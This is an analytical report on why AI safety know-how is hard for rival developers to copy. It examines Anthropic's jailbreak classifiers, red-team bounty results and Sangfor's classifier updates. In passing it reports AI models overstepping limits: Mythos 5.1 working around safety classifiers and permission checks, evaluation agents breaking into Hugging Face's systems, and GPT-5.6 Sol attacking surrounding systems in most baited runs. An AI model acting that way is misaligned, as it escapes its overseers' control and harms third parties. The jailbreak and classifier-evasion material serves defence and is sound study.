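# AI safety know-how that is hard for rival developers to copy

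## What safety know-how is and why copying matters

Safety know-how is everything a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) needs to make a model safe in use and keep it safe. It includes data, tools, settings and skill as well as published methods. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models or ones close to them, publish a good deal about safety but leave a good deal of their know-how unpublished, including some that they probably could not write down.

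When safeguards are easy to copy, one that a single company invents can soon protect the users of every other company's models. But companies then have less reason to invent them, because competitors get free what the inventor paid for. A safeguard that is hard to copy gives its inventor an advantage worth paying for, but leaves people who depend on other developers' models without the protection.

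### How a developer makes a model safe

Work on safety starts before a large language model exists, when its developer chooses the enormous body of text it will first learn from. Learning from this text is called pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* (September 2026) lists quality filtering, removal of duplicates and safety filtering among the steps before training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the report on tests and risks issued with those models, is about as brief on training data. It describes the data as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets and text that other models generated. The section on training data and process fills less than one page of more than 200, and gives neither the proportions of the mix nor the rules of the filters.

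A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given, even if that text is harmful. Developers then train its behaviour by having people or other models grade its answers and adjusting the model towards answers that score well. Anthropic trains towards a written statement of values that it calls a constitution, and pays crowd workers to choose between answers and to attack the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports gains from better training of refusals. On the company's own tests for jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credited "new training techniques for model robustness" but did not describe them there. A competitor reading the announcement learns that a large improvement is possible, which is useful, but learns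 very little about how to achieve it.

Anthropic tests snapshots of a model during training. It also tests a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards to find out what the model is capable of without them. Both companies and outside testers do red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. OpenAI now uses automated attackers as well as human ones.

Even a well-trained model sometimes complies with dangerous requests, so developers add safeguard classifiers, separate models that read prompts or answers and block dangerous ones. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that work on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Anthropic's two September releases show how much of a model's safety can depend on safeguards around it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers set by training, but different safeguards,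 so Fable is open to the public while only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos. The hard part is deciding how strict to make a classifier, because one strict enough to stop attackers can also block honest biologists and security engineers. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still trigger more readily than those on its Opus 5 model.

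After release, developers monitor how their models are used. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes checking all outside use in which the model operates tools, at "significant compute cost". When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored outputs. A pre-release test of a few thousand cases could easily miss behaviour that rare. This is a fair argument for monitoring real use at scale, and it gives companies with heavily used models an advantage.

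When someone finds a new jailbreak, the developer fixes the weakness and adds the attack to a regression test, a set of old attacks that every later model must withstand. OpenAI runs a round-the-clock rapid-response programme for new findings. It also builds tests from accidents. During a cybersecurity evaluation, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and set bait around them to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, took the bait in 56% of runs, while Astra took it in none.

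Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) follows a similar order: model training, safeguards during use, then monitoring and action against offending accounts. The outline is therefore common knowledge. A newcomer could list the same steps in an afternoon but would still lack the filtered data, records of past attacks, classifier settings and experience needed to carry them out.

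### Why companies underinvest in knowledge

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) argues that competing firms will do too little research, mainly because research produces information. Information may be expensive to produce, but passing it on often costs next to nothing, so a buyer can resell it in competition with the firm that produced it. The firm will also struggle to agree a price, because a buyer cannot judge what the information is worth before seeing it and has no need to pay afterwards. Nor can the firm keep the information entirely to itself, since using it in a product reveals some of it and employees who change jobs take some with them. Patents give only limited protection. Arrow gives the example of an inventor who learns that a metal resists heat and then tries chemically related metals. The inventor is already using the result, but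 no workable patent law could charge for that use.

A spillover is the part of one company's investment in knowledge that benefits other companies without payment. Appropriability is the degree to which a company can keep the returns on knowledge it paid to produce. Suppose a piece of safety research costs $10 million, is worth $6 million to the developer that does it, and would be worth $3 million to each of four rivals. The industry would gain $18 million for $10 million, but no single company has a reason to start. Arrow expected this underinvestment to be worst in basic research, whose results are mostly used in other people's research, and he added that firms are also reluctant to do research because it is risky.

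Arrow also argued that because passing information on costs so little, the best use of existing information is to give it to everyone. A firm that can keep its discoveries private has a reason to make them, but keeping them private leaves them underused. Arrow saw no way for a private market to avoid this problem, and concluded that governments or other bodies outside the profit system would have to pay for much research.

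The argument also applies fairly well to AI safety. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that a company bears the full cost of its safety measures while much of the benefit goes to others, so each company is tempted to wait for another to invest. They use the standard definition of a public good, which is something that is available to everyone and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Know-how kept inside one company meets only the second condition, because the company can exclude others from using it. Under the paper's classification, that makes it a club good, like an academic journal behind a subscription.

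Safety differs from Arrow's metal because an unsafe model can harm people who neither built it nor bought it, such as the patients of a hospital whose network an attacker shuts down with the model's help. This kind of harm is a safety externality, and it is a separate problem from the spillover. Even a developer that could keep all its safety discoveries secret, and so had no spillover problem, would spend too little on safety, because much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on strangers who pay it nothing. The underuse that results from secrecy is also more serious for safety. When a metals firm keeps a discovery secret, its competitors' customers pay more or get a worse product, whereas the harm from an AI company keeping a safeguard secret may fall on anyone.

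### Copying is not free

Arrow's case depends on information being cheap to pass on, an assumption that the innovation scholar Eric von Hippel challenged. Von Hippel (1994), in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, defined the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra spending needed to move it to a particular place in a form that a particular recipient can use. By this definition, knowledge can be sticky whether or not anyone has written it down. In one of his examples, physicists had trouble copying each other's gravity-wave detectors. One of them told an interviewer that the critical detail might be how the builder glued on a component, and that the builder might forget to mention that the technician always weighed it down with a copy of a physics journal. That fact is easy to write down, but nobody knows in advance which of a thousand such facts will matter,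 so the copier needs all of them.

Von Hippel also cited a 1977 study by the economist David Teece of 26 projects that moved industrial technology between countries. Passing on and absorbing know-how beyond what the machines and blueprints contained accounted for between 2% and 59% of total project costs, with an average of 19%. Both sides were cooperating in these projects, and a rival copying without help would presumably do worse. The figures are old and come from industry, so they are not an estimate for AI, but they are enough to reject a default assumption that transferring know-how costs nothing.

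Some knowledge is sticky because it is tacit, meaning that it consists of skill or judgement its holder cannot fully put into words. Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick out a friend's face among thousands but cannot say how they do it. Tacit knowledge is only one part of sticky knowledge, as von Hippel notes in *Collected Papers of Eric von Hippel*, but people tend to call any know-how that is hard to transfer "tacit", including know-how that a patient engineer could document in a month.

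How hard know-how is to transfer also depends on the recipient. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used the title phrase for a firm's ability to recognise, understand and use outside knowledge, and argued that this ability rests mainly on what the firm already knows. They cite an experiment in which students who had already learned the programming language Pascal picked up a second one, LISP, much more effectively than students who learned LISP first. They also argued that in fast-moving fields, a firm that stops investing may lose the ability to see what it is missing and then have no reason to start again, which they called lockout.

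Absorptive capacity also weakens Arrow's conclusion. If a company must do its own research to use what leaks from rivals, more leakage gives it a reason to do more research. Cohen and Levinthal tested this on 1970s data from 318 American manufacturing firms and found that research spending rose with leakage in two industries, chemicals and electrical equipment. The evidence is thin, because the result fell just short of significance under one of their statistical methods and they did not consider it a direct test of their model. They expected the effect to be strong where outside knowledge is hard to absorb and where a rival's progress does little damage to a company's own profits. Frontier AI seems to meet the first condition but probably not the second, since a handful of companies compete for the same customers. The theory therefore does not settle whether, or how much, leakage discourages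 safety research at these companies.

### Four reasons why know-how stays put

Von Hippel grouped all the causes together, including an owner's decision to charge for access, because he wanted to study the effects of stickiness. Anyone who wants to spread safety know-how has to separate the causes, since a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

Some safety know-how can't be put into words. An experienced red-teamer may sense from a slightly odd refusal that a certain line of prompting will get the model to comply, but be unable to say what was odd. This kind of skill spreads through hiring, secondments or long joint work rather than through written reports. It is uncertain how much of red-teaming depends on it. OpenAI's automated attackers suggest that at least part of the skill can be built into software, which is far easier to share.

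In other cases, everyone knows what the know-how is, but moving it is expensive. For example, a developer that received another's library of old jailbreaks, along with the regression tests built on it, would have to convert the attacks to its own formats, decide which ones count as failures under its own rules, and staff a team to deal with the results. The remedy is mostly money and engineering, especially work on common standards. A small example is the common rating system for jailbreaks that OpenAI says it is working out with industry partners. Once companies grade attacks the same way, each later exchange takes less work.

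A third kind of know-how is easy to transfer but does not work on the recipient's model. A classifier trained on one model's activations is a small file that an engineer could send in seconds, but it would not work on a different model because the same numbers would represent something else there. Greater openness from the owner or more money for the transfer would not fix this. The recipient needs the recipe and the labelled examples to train a classifier for its own model, or researchers need to find methods that work across models.

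Some know-how stays with one company because that company chooses not to share it. Anthropic could list what is in its "proprietary mix" of training data, and AI companies could publish finished research that they now choose to withhold. Payment, agreements between companies or a legal duty to disclose could make this know-how available quickly, but using them would not always be wise. A full list of attacks that still succeed would help attackers as much as defenders, which is a reason to share it among vetted developers rather than post it publicly. Blomquist and colleagues write that some safety work also makes models more capable, so sharing that work would also help rivals build more capable models.

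The four obstacles to copying look much the same from outside, because all an observer sees is that one company has a working safeguard and another does not. Several obstacles can also apply to a single safeguard, which might depend on secret training examples, a fit to one model's activations and a threshold that somebody set by feel. A disclosure law would then release only the examples. The first question for each kind of know-how is therefore how much of it stays with the company that paid for it, and why. The second is whether the part that stays gives developers a return on safety that they would otherwise lose to their rivals, or mainly leaves some of them selling models much less safe than others already know how to make.

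## What a published safeguard leaves out: Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers

Anthropic has described its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, in far more detail than companies usually give about their safeguards. Two papers, published a year apart, explain how Anthropic trained them, with formulas, test results and a list of mistakes to avoid. This should make them easier to copy than most safeguards. If a rival still can't get the same protection from the papers, it will probably get even less by copying a safeguard that a developer describes in one paragraph of a system card.

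Both papers focus on universal jailbreaks, which are single prompting strategies that get a model to answer most of the dangerous questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner who cannot check the answers needs reliable help with nearly all of them, so a jailbreak that works on one question in ten is much less useful.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

The first paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), starts from a list of plain-English rules about which content to allow and which to block. The researchers call the list a constitution, though it is separate from the statement of values that Anthropic uses to train Claude. A helpful-only model wrote questions covering every category in the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model removed any refusals. The researchers made more examples by translating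 these, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and added harmless material from outside contractors.

Anthropic then fine-tuned two language models, training them a little further on the labelled examples for a narrow job. One scores prompts, and the other scores the answer after every token (a word or piece of a word), so the system can stop a dangerous answer partway through.

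Adding examples generated from the rules about harmless content raised robustness by more than 40%, probably because a classifier that can tell ordinary chemistry from weapons chemistry can run at a stricter setting without blocking students.

Anthropic tested two main versions, whose results are easy to confuse. The first guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a programme with rewards of up to $15,000, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking it and found no universal jailbreak. But it also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for a commercial product. The second version used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with rules on chemical weapons only, many more harmless categories and new thresholds. It cut the success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, but required 23.7% more compute and raised the refusal rate by 0.38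 percentage points. The rise in refusals, about 19 in 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant.

People therefore spent those thousands of hours attacking the first version, not the second, whose overhead was low enough to be practical. Anthropic's public announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), fills part of the gap by reporting a week-long open challenge against classifiers for chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question put in about 3,700 hours between them, and one entry was a universal jailbreak.

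### The cheaper 2026 design

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that attackers had found ways past classifiers that scored prompts and answers separately. The researchers switched to a single "exchange" classifier that scores the answer together with the prompt, but it needed 50% more compute. To reduce compute, they built a cascade, in which a lighter classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a better one. The first stage never refuses a request itself, so users don't notice its false alarms.

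In the final version a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the guarded model's own activations, replaces the cheap first stage. At each token $t$ the probe takes the activations from every layer of the model, joined into one long list $\psi_t$, and computes a score

$$z_t = W^{\top}\psi_t + b$$

where training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$. A higher score means that the exchange is more likely to be harmful. The guarded model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for the probe, against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

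Scores for single tokens jump about, and one stray spike could block a harmless answer. During training the probe therefore uses the average over the last $M$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

A window of about 16 tokens worked best. In live use, an exponential moving average replaces the window because it needs only one stored number.

Labels cause another problem. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token, including the innocent opening of a conversation that turns dangerous later. Ordinary training would push the probe to treat the opening as suspicious too. The researchers instead weight each position by how harmful the probe currently rates it:

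$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $y$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is the standard penalty for a wrong probability. The setting $\tau$, which was 1 in the experiments, controls how strongly the weight is concentrated on the highest scores.

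In an exchange with four positions whose smoothed scores are −3, −3, −1 and 3, the last position gets about 98% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the low scores at the start have almost no effect on training. If it is harmless, training heavily penalizes the false alarm at the end. This weighting suits a system in which a single flag cuts off the rest of an answer.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two scores:

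$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Keeping the probe's score in the final decision helps because the two classifiers tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

The paper compares four systems. In the table below, the compute column shows the extra compute each system needs, scaled so that the oldest is 100, and the last column shows the share of real queries refused. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

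| System | Extra compute (oldest = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

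### Judging the results from outside

The saving in compute is too large to be due to chance. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that Anthropic's system would add roughly 1% extra compute if it guarded Claude Opus 4. The improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but the drop from the oldest system in the table is about a third, and the final system refuses more than the cascade it replaced.

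The security figures are the hardest to judge. The vulnerability rate appears to have fallen by 73%, but the new system's rate is based on one discovery. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities. If the new system were no better, testers would still find one or none by luck about 12% of the time, since $e^{-3.7}(1+3.7)\approx 0.12$. That probability rises to about 15% after allowing for uncertainty in the old rate, which is estimated from 13 cases. The evidence of improvement over the cascade is weaker still, because at the cascade's rate testers would have found one or none about half the time.

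The three newer systems all score the prompt and the answer together, so pooling their results gives a better test of that idea. They had 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so scoring the two together probably helps.

All these percentages depend on attempts being independent, which they are not. One person may send thousands of variations on a single approach, so the real uncertainty is wider. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the test before trying the cascade, replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top reward to $35,000 and giving participants the old questions with their marking schemes. The classifiers guarded different models in different rounds. The number of attempts also depends partly on the classifier, because the researchers counted only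 people whose queries it had refused more than 5% of the time.

A further reason for caution is that expert testers working outside the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade, though it took considerable effort and automated tools. No participant in the programme found one.

Better evidence for the final design comes from a fixed set of about 7,000 red-team exchanges, where a probe and a classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone. This comparison holds the attacks constant, which the live tests could not do. But the researchers chose the best mix of the two scores on the same data they used to test it, which slightly inflates the result, and outsiders can't check it because they don't have access to the exchanges.

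### What the papers state

Together the papers give the whole design: the order of the stages, the loss functions, the window length, the use of all layers and the underlying models. Sharma and colleagues publish their chemical-weapons rules, including a long list of harmless topics, the instructions they placed around each conversation for the classifier, and their method for grading attacks. Cunningham and colleagues mostly calibrated to a target refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that any rival can download.

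The practical tips may save a rival more time than the formulas. Low-quality model-written attacks in the training data can make a classifier worse. It is better to start from a model that has only been pretrained, because one already trained to refuse retains the definition of harm from that training. When training a probe, recomputing activations is faster than moving stored ones around. These tips are the AI equivalent of the physics journal in von Hippel's gravity-wave example.

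Knowing the weights 0.55 and 0.45 would help a rival very little. An equal split did almost as well in the earlier experiments, and the right split depends on the scale of each classifier's scores, so a rival would have to fit its own.

### What a rival can rebuild at a cost

Anthropic doesn't release the weights of Claude Haiku 4.5, so a rival needs a small language model of its own for the second classifier. The quality of that model matters, since larger classifiers in the 2025 experiments caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms and raised fewer false alarms on difficult chemistry at the same level of robustness.

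The probe is easier to rebuild. Its weights work only on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a rival can train a new probe on its own model, and Anthropic trained its probe with only about a quarter of its classifier data. Probes may not work as well on other models. A company that can reach another developer's model only through a paid interface normally can't see the activations, so it would have to use something like the cascade, which needed about eight times as much compute.

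Rival developers can also produce the training data. The recipe calls for a helpful-only model, which a frontier developer can make from one of its existing models. Writing rules for biological or nuclear weapons takes expert advice, but other developers can hire advisers similar to Anthropic's. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's report on the safeguards it switched on with Claude Opus 4, names the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity group SecureBio among those the company consulted.

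A rival can't download Anthropic's red-team exchanges, but it can pay people to attack its own system. Anthropic paid $95,000 in its invitation-only programme and $55,000 in the public challenge. Staff time and computing cost extra, but these are small sums for a frontier developer.

Training a classifier on past attacks can make it much better at blocking new ones. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an experiment that split about 16,000 red-team prompts by date. Anthropic had a model write variations on the earlier half and trained a new classifier on them, which cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes. The later attacks came from the same red-team programme as the earlier ones and probably resembled them, so the gain against outside attackers would be smaller. False alarms on advanced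 biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Still, a rival that ran its own red-team programme could patch its classifier about as fast as Anthropic does.

### What the papers do not pass on

Sharma and colleagues state that they left out some details for security. The largest omission is the set of rules Anthropic actually used. The published rules deal with chemical weapons, but Anthropic says in its account of the launch that the classifiers that first protected Claude Opus 4 covered only biological weapons. It also declined to say which threats it had prioritised, to avoid encouraging anyone to attempt them. A rival that copied the published rules would therefore have a classifier for chemical weapons, not biological ones. Advisers could help it write biological rules, but it could not check whether these covered the same routes to a weapon as Anthropic's.

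Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for the first stage of the cascade so that it flagged "the vast majority" of examples in internal red-team data, but they publish neither the threshold nor the data. The threshold alone would be useless to a rival, because another model's scores would be on a different scale. The rival would still lack a good basis for deciding how many biologists to inconvenience in order to stop one more attacker.

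Anthropic is still working out how strict its own models' safeguards should be. In August 2026 it loosened the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5 after release. Constantin (2026), in *'Access versus catastrophe'*, a report for the technology site The Next Web, writes that this cut blocked requests by about 85%. A change that large suggests that the launch setting was a cautious guess and that Anthropic needed evidence from real use to improve it.

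A company can find out how a classifier affects its customers only by running it on live traffic. The 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a standard chemistry test, but 26% of those from a much harder, graduate-level one. A classifier that users of a homework app barely notice could therefore infuriate staff at a pharmaceutical company. Anthropic's 0.05% figure depends on its users as well as its classifier, so a rival would have to measure its own.

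The papers also give little detail about the serving infrastructure, the software and hardware that run the classifiers alongside the model. Parts of this infrastructure affect how much compute the classifiers need. The cascade cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier. A factor of three came from updating the second-stage classifier with a newer model and a more efficient pipeline, and only about 1.8 came from splitting the work into two stages. A rival that copied the design but ran it on slower software would save much less compute.

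Infrastructure affects security too. One report in the invited programme looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced it to a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A much larger gap came to light in August 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had been off for 11 months on exchanges with contractors. A classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it, and even its developer lost track of a route around it. Whatever Anthropic published, a rival would still have to do the dull organisational work of making sure that all its own products, partners and internal tools use the safeguard.

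The papers also date quickly. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a further layer that Anthropic has run since June 2026, in which Claude assesses each conversation just after responding. On Claude Fable 5, this layer caught 94% of the high-priority conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, with 1% false alarms. It also exposed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and Anthropic used it to improve its other classifiers. The paper includes the wording of the instruction to Claude only as an illustration. Even a perfect copy of the January 2026 system would lack the improvements Anthropic has since made using evidence from its own users.

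### How far a competent rival would get

A frontier developer with a few engineers who have trained classifiers before could probably get the published design running on its own model within months. Anthropic took about four months from the first paper to guarding Claude Opus 4, and a follower can skip most of the approaches that failed. The follower would also have the probe, the second classifier, synthetic training data and a sensible first threshold from WildChat.

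A rival developer copying Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers would have to buy biosecurity advice, harmless queries from contractors and several rounds of attack by skilled red-teamers, which it could do fairly quickly. It would also have to collect false alarms and new attacks from its own customers, which would be slow if it had few customers. It would have to learn how strict to be, how to retrain without blocking honest users more often, and how to find the products where somebody forgot to switch the classifier on. Spending money would not speed up this learning much, except perhaps by hiring people who have already done it.

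A copy at this early stage can still be hard to break. Anthropic's first prototype withstood thousands of hours of attack by refusing nearly half of all traffic. A newcomer with the published method but little harmless data and no history of tuning would face much the same choice between a strict classifier that drives customers away and a loose one that lets more attacks through. The know-how missing from the papers is largely what eases this trade-off, and a company short of customers will be tempted to choose the loose classifier.

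## Training data, user traffic and red-team findings

Some kinds of data missing from Anthropic's papers would be much harder for a rival to replace than others. A company can generate training examples within a day and hire people to attack its model, but it can't get logs of real misuse without real users.

### Examples made for training

A safety training example is either a conversation labeled harmful or harmless, or a conversation with a better and a worse answer. Developers can have models write these examples from a list of rules, as Anthropic did. They can also start from hand-picked examples and existing datasets, which is the approach in *Fence* (2026), a paper on small safeguard classifiers.

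In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) give unusually exact figures for the time and data that Sangfor, a Chinese security company that employs some of them, needs to update a small classifier that screens its customers' AI traffic. When staff confirm a new threat, they spend about two hours writing a description and collecting at least 30 examples. Commercial and open language models then write about 4,000 more in roughly five hours, half harmful and half harmless. The harmless examples for gambling include requests for material that discourages it, which serve the same purpose as the ordinary chemistry in Anthropic's training data.

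Checking labels and choosing which examples to keep takes another three hours. The examples kept are mainly those that the current classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence. Training takes about six hours on eight H100 chips. The whole update takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when Sangfor's staff did the work by hand. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, the basic training run costs less than $150.

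That price excludes the data Sangfor had already paid for. The models make many of the new examples by rewriting requests from Sangfor's labelled pool. The classifier's original training set had about 200,000 records, and staff made most of them to customers' requirements. A newcomer would have to start from public collections. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) draws on about a dozen, including red-team conversations that Anthropic released in 2022. Another of these collections, BeaverTails, has a noncommercial licence, so a company can't simply build it into a product.

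Public examples are quite effective for training ordinary refusals. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, trained three open models on a public dataset using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The average success rate of one well-known jailbreak fell from 41% to under 3%, though the models also refused more harmless requests. The models were small and the jailbreak was old, so a frontier developer facing determined attackers would need more than this kind of training.

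The general examples go out of date slowly, because a request for help with a burglary changes little from year to year. But their effect on a model can weaken with further training. When Guan and colleagues trained the same models further on harmless instructions, the jailbreak's success rate rose back to 44%. A developer may therefore need to reuse its safety examples after each later round of training, which is easy if it already owns a good set.

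Specialist examples are harder to replace. In *ExpGuard* (2026), a classifier trained on examples from specialist fields, with 1.5 billion weights, beat every larger classifier in the comparison on a test from those fields. The same team built the training set and the test, which favors its classifier, but the result still suggests that a few well-chosen experts can make up for a lot of computing power.

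### Logs of real use and misuse

A service produces logs as it runs, so collecting them takes little effort, but finding the misuse in them takes much more. After a classifier flags suspicious queries, a person or a model still has to work out which were attacks. The attacks the classifier missed are harder to find because they look like ordinary queries.

Sangfor looks for gaps in its classifier's training data by comparing each conversation with that data and picking out the least familiar ones. Software groups similar conversations together, and once a group reaches 30, staff decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in how people use the service, or noise. Customers find many of the gaps first. Ming and colleagues give the example of a bank that noticed requests for help with gambling getting past the classifier.

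A company with a lot of user traffic may still be unable to learn from it. *CorrectGuard* (2026), which estimates how often a classifier is right, had no labelled data from real use and used 13 public datasets instead. It also warns that privacy rules can stop even automated checkers from reading users' text.

The nearest public substitute for private user traffic is WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. It can help a rival choose a first threshold for a classifier, but it doesn't include the latest attacks. This kind of data goes out of date quickly. Between April and June 2026, Sangfor had to address 15 kinds of threat that its classifier had missed.

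The table below averages Ming and colleagues' test results for six of those threats. It compares Sangfor's classifier, before and after six updates, with YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the strongest open classifier they tested. The F1 score is lowered by both missed threats and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100.

| Test | Open classifier | Sangfor, March 2026 | Sangfor, after six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
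| Three new ways to disguise a request | 84.6 | 71.6 | 97.0 |
| Three new harmful topics | 61.2 | 45.0 | 98.8 |
| Three published attacks, rebuilt for the test | 86.6 | 76.2 | 94.5 |
| Six public benchmarks | 88.4 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

The open classifier, which is nearly five times the size of Sangfor's, does slightly better on public benchmarks but much worse on threats that Sangfor's customers had just encountered. The benchmark scores therefore don't show most of what Sangfor gained from its traffic.

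The comparison favours Sangfor, which drew most of these tests from its own traffic and chose threats that its old classifier had missed. One of the new topics is misinformation about territorial sovereignty. A classifier whose rules don't cover that topic will let it through, which doesn't mean it is bad at spotting harm. The comparison also isn't a clean test of public against proprietary data, because a model with public weights may have been trained on private data. A clean test would train one model twice, once on each kind of data. The table is still fairly good evidence that fresh data works better than stale data, since Sangfor's classifier kept the same design and underlying model throughout.

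### Records of successful attacks

Records of successful attacks take the most work per example to collect, because most attempts fail. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that red-teamers spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's final system to find one serious vulnerability. Successes also tend to take longer as the defence improves. Four jailbreaks got answers to every test question from the oldest system, after an average of 27 hours' work each. Only one did so against its replacement, and it took 100 hours. These figures are rough because there were so few successes, but the increase is what one would expect.

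Red-teamers hired to attack a poorly defended model will mostly find easy attacks, which teach its developer little about the attacks that get past a strong defence. A company also needs additional red-teamers for testing, beyond those whose work it uses for training. Anthropic tested its probes only on exchanges from people whose work it had never used to train a classifier, because otherwise a good score might only mean that the classifier had learned those people's habits.

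An attack record loses much of its training value once the developer has fixed the weakness, though it remains useful as a regression test. Publishing it can also spoil it as a test, because other developers may train on it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available classifiers on published prompts and on 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B got 91.0% of the published prompts right but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suspects that the developers had trained on the published prompts.

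That may be so, but the new prompts may also simply have been harder, since about half of them presented harmful requests as research or business. One of IBM's classifiers lost only 6.5 points. The study's listed sources also add up to 1,545 prompts, but it reports 1,445. For these reasons, the exact size of the performance gap deserves little weight. Still, a company that has tested its classifier only on public attacks should not be very confident in it.

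### Do more users make better classifiers?

A developer with more users sees more misuse, which it can use to improve its classifiers. Better classifiers block fewer honest customers, which should attract more users. If this loop continues, the largest companies will keep pulling further ahead on safety, and publishing methods will do little to help the rest catch up.

Some evidence suggests that the gains from more training data slow down early. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on about a quarter of their data because using more did not improve it. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, found much the same at NVIDIA with classifiers that write out their reasoning. On public safety tests, the average F1 was 0.828 with 500 training examples, 0.842 with 5,000 and 0.841 with the full dataset.

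Other studies found that more data kept helping. Guan and colleagues found that DPO kept making their smallest model safer as they increased its training data. *GuardReasoner* (2025) also reports gains from adding data. *TRACE* (2026) compared two classifiers built on Qwen models, YuFeng-XGuard-8B and Qwen3Guard-8B, and the one with more training data did better. The paper calls this result suggestive because the classifiers also differed in data quality and training details.

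These findings conflict less than they seem to. A linear probe is a very simple classifier and may soon learn all it can. Anthropic's training data were also synthetic and followed a fixed set of rules, so the unused three-quarters probably resembled the quarter that was used. The probe result is a good reason not to generate four times as many synthetic conversations. It is much weaker evidence about the value of a month of new attacks from real users. Cunningham and colleagues themselves suggest that data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

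Sangfor's results support this reading, since training on one threat did little for the next. Earlier updates raised the classifier's score on each of the last five threats by only 3 to 11 points, and an update aimed at that threat then took the score to 97 or higher. A developer soon has enough examples of any one threat, but it has to notice each new threat separately, and user traffic helps it do so.

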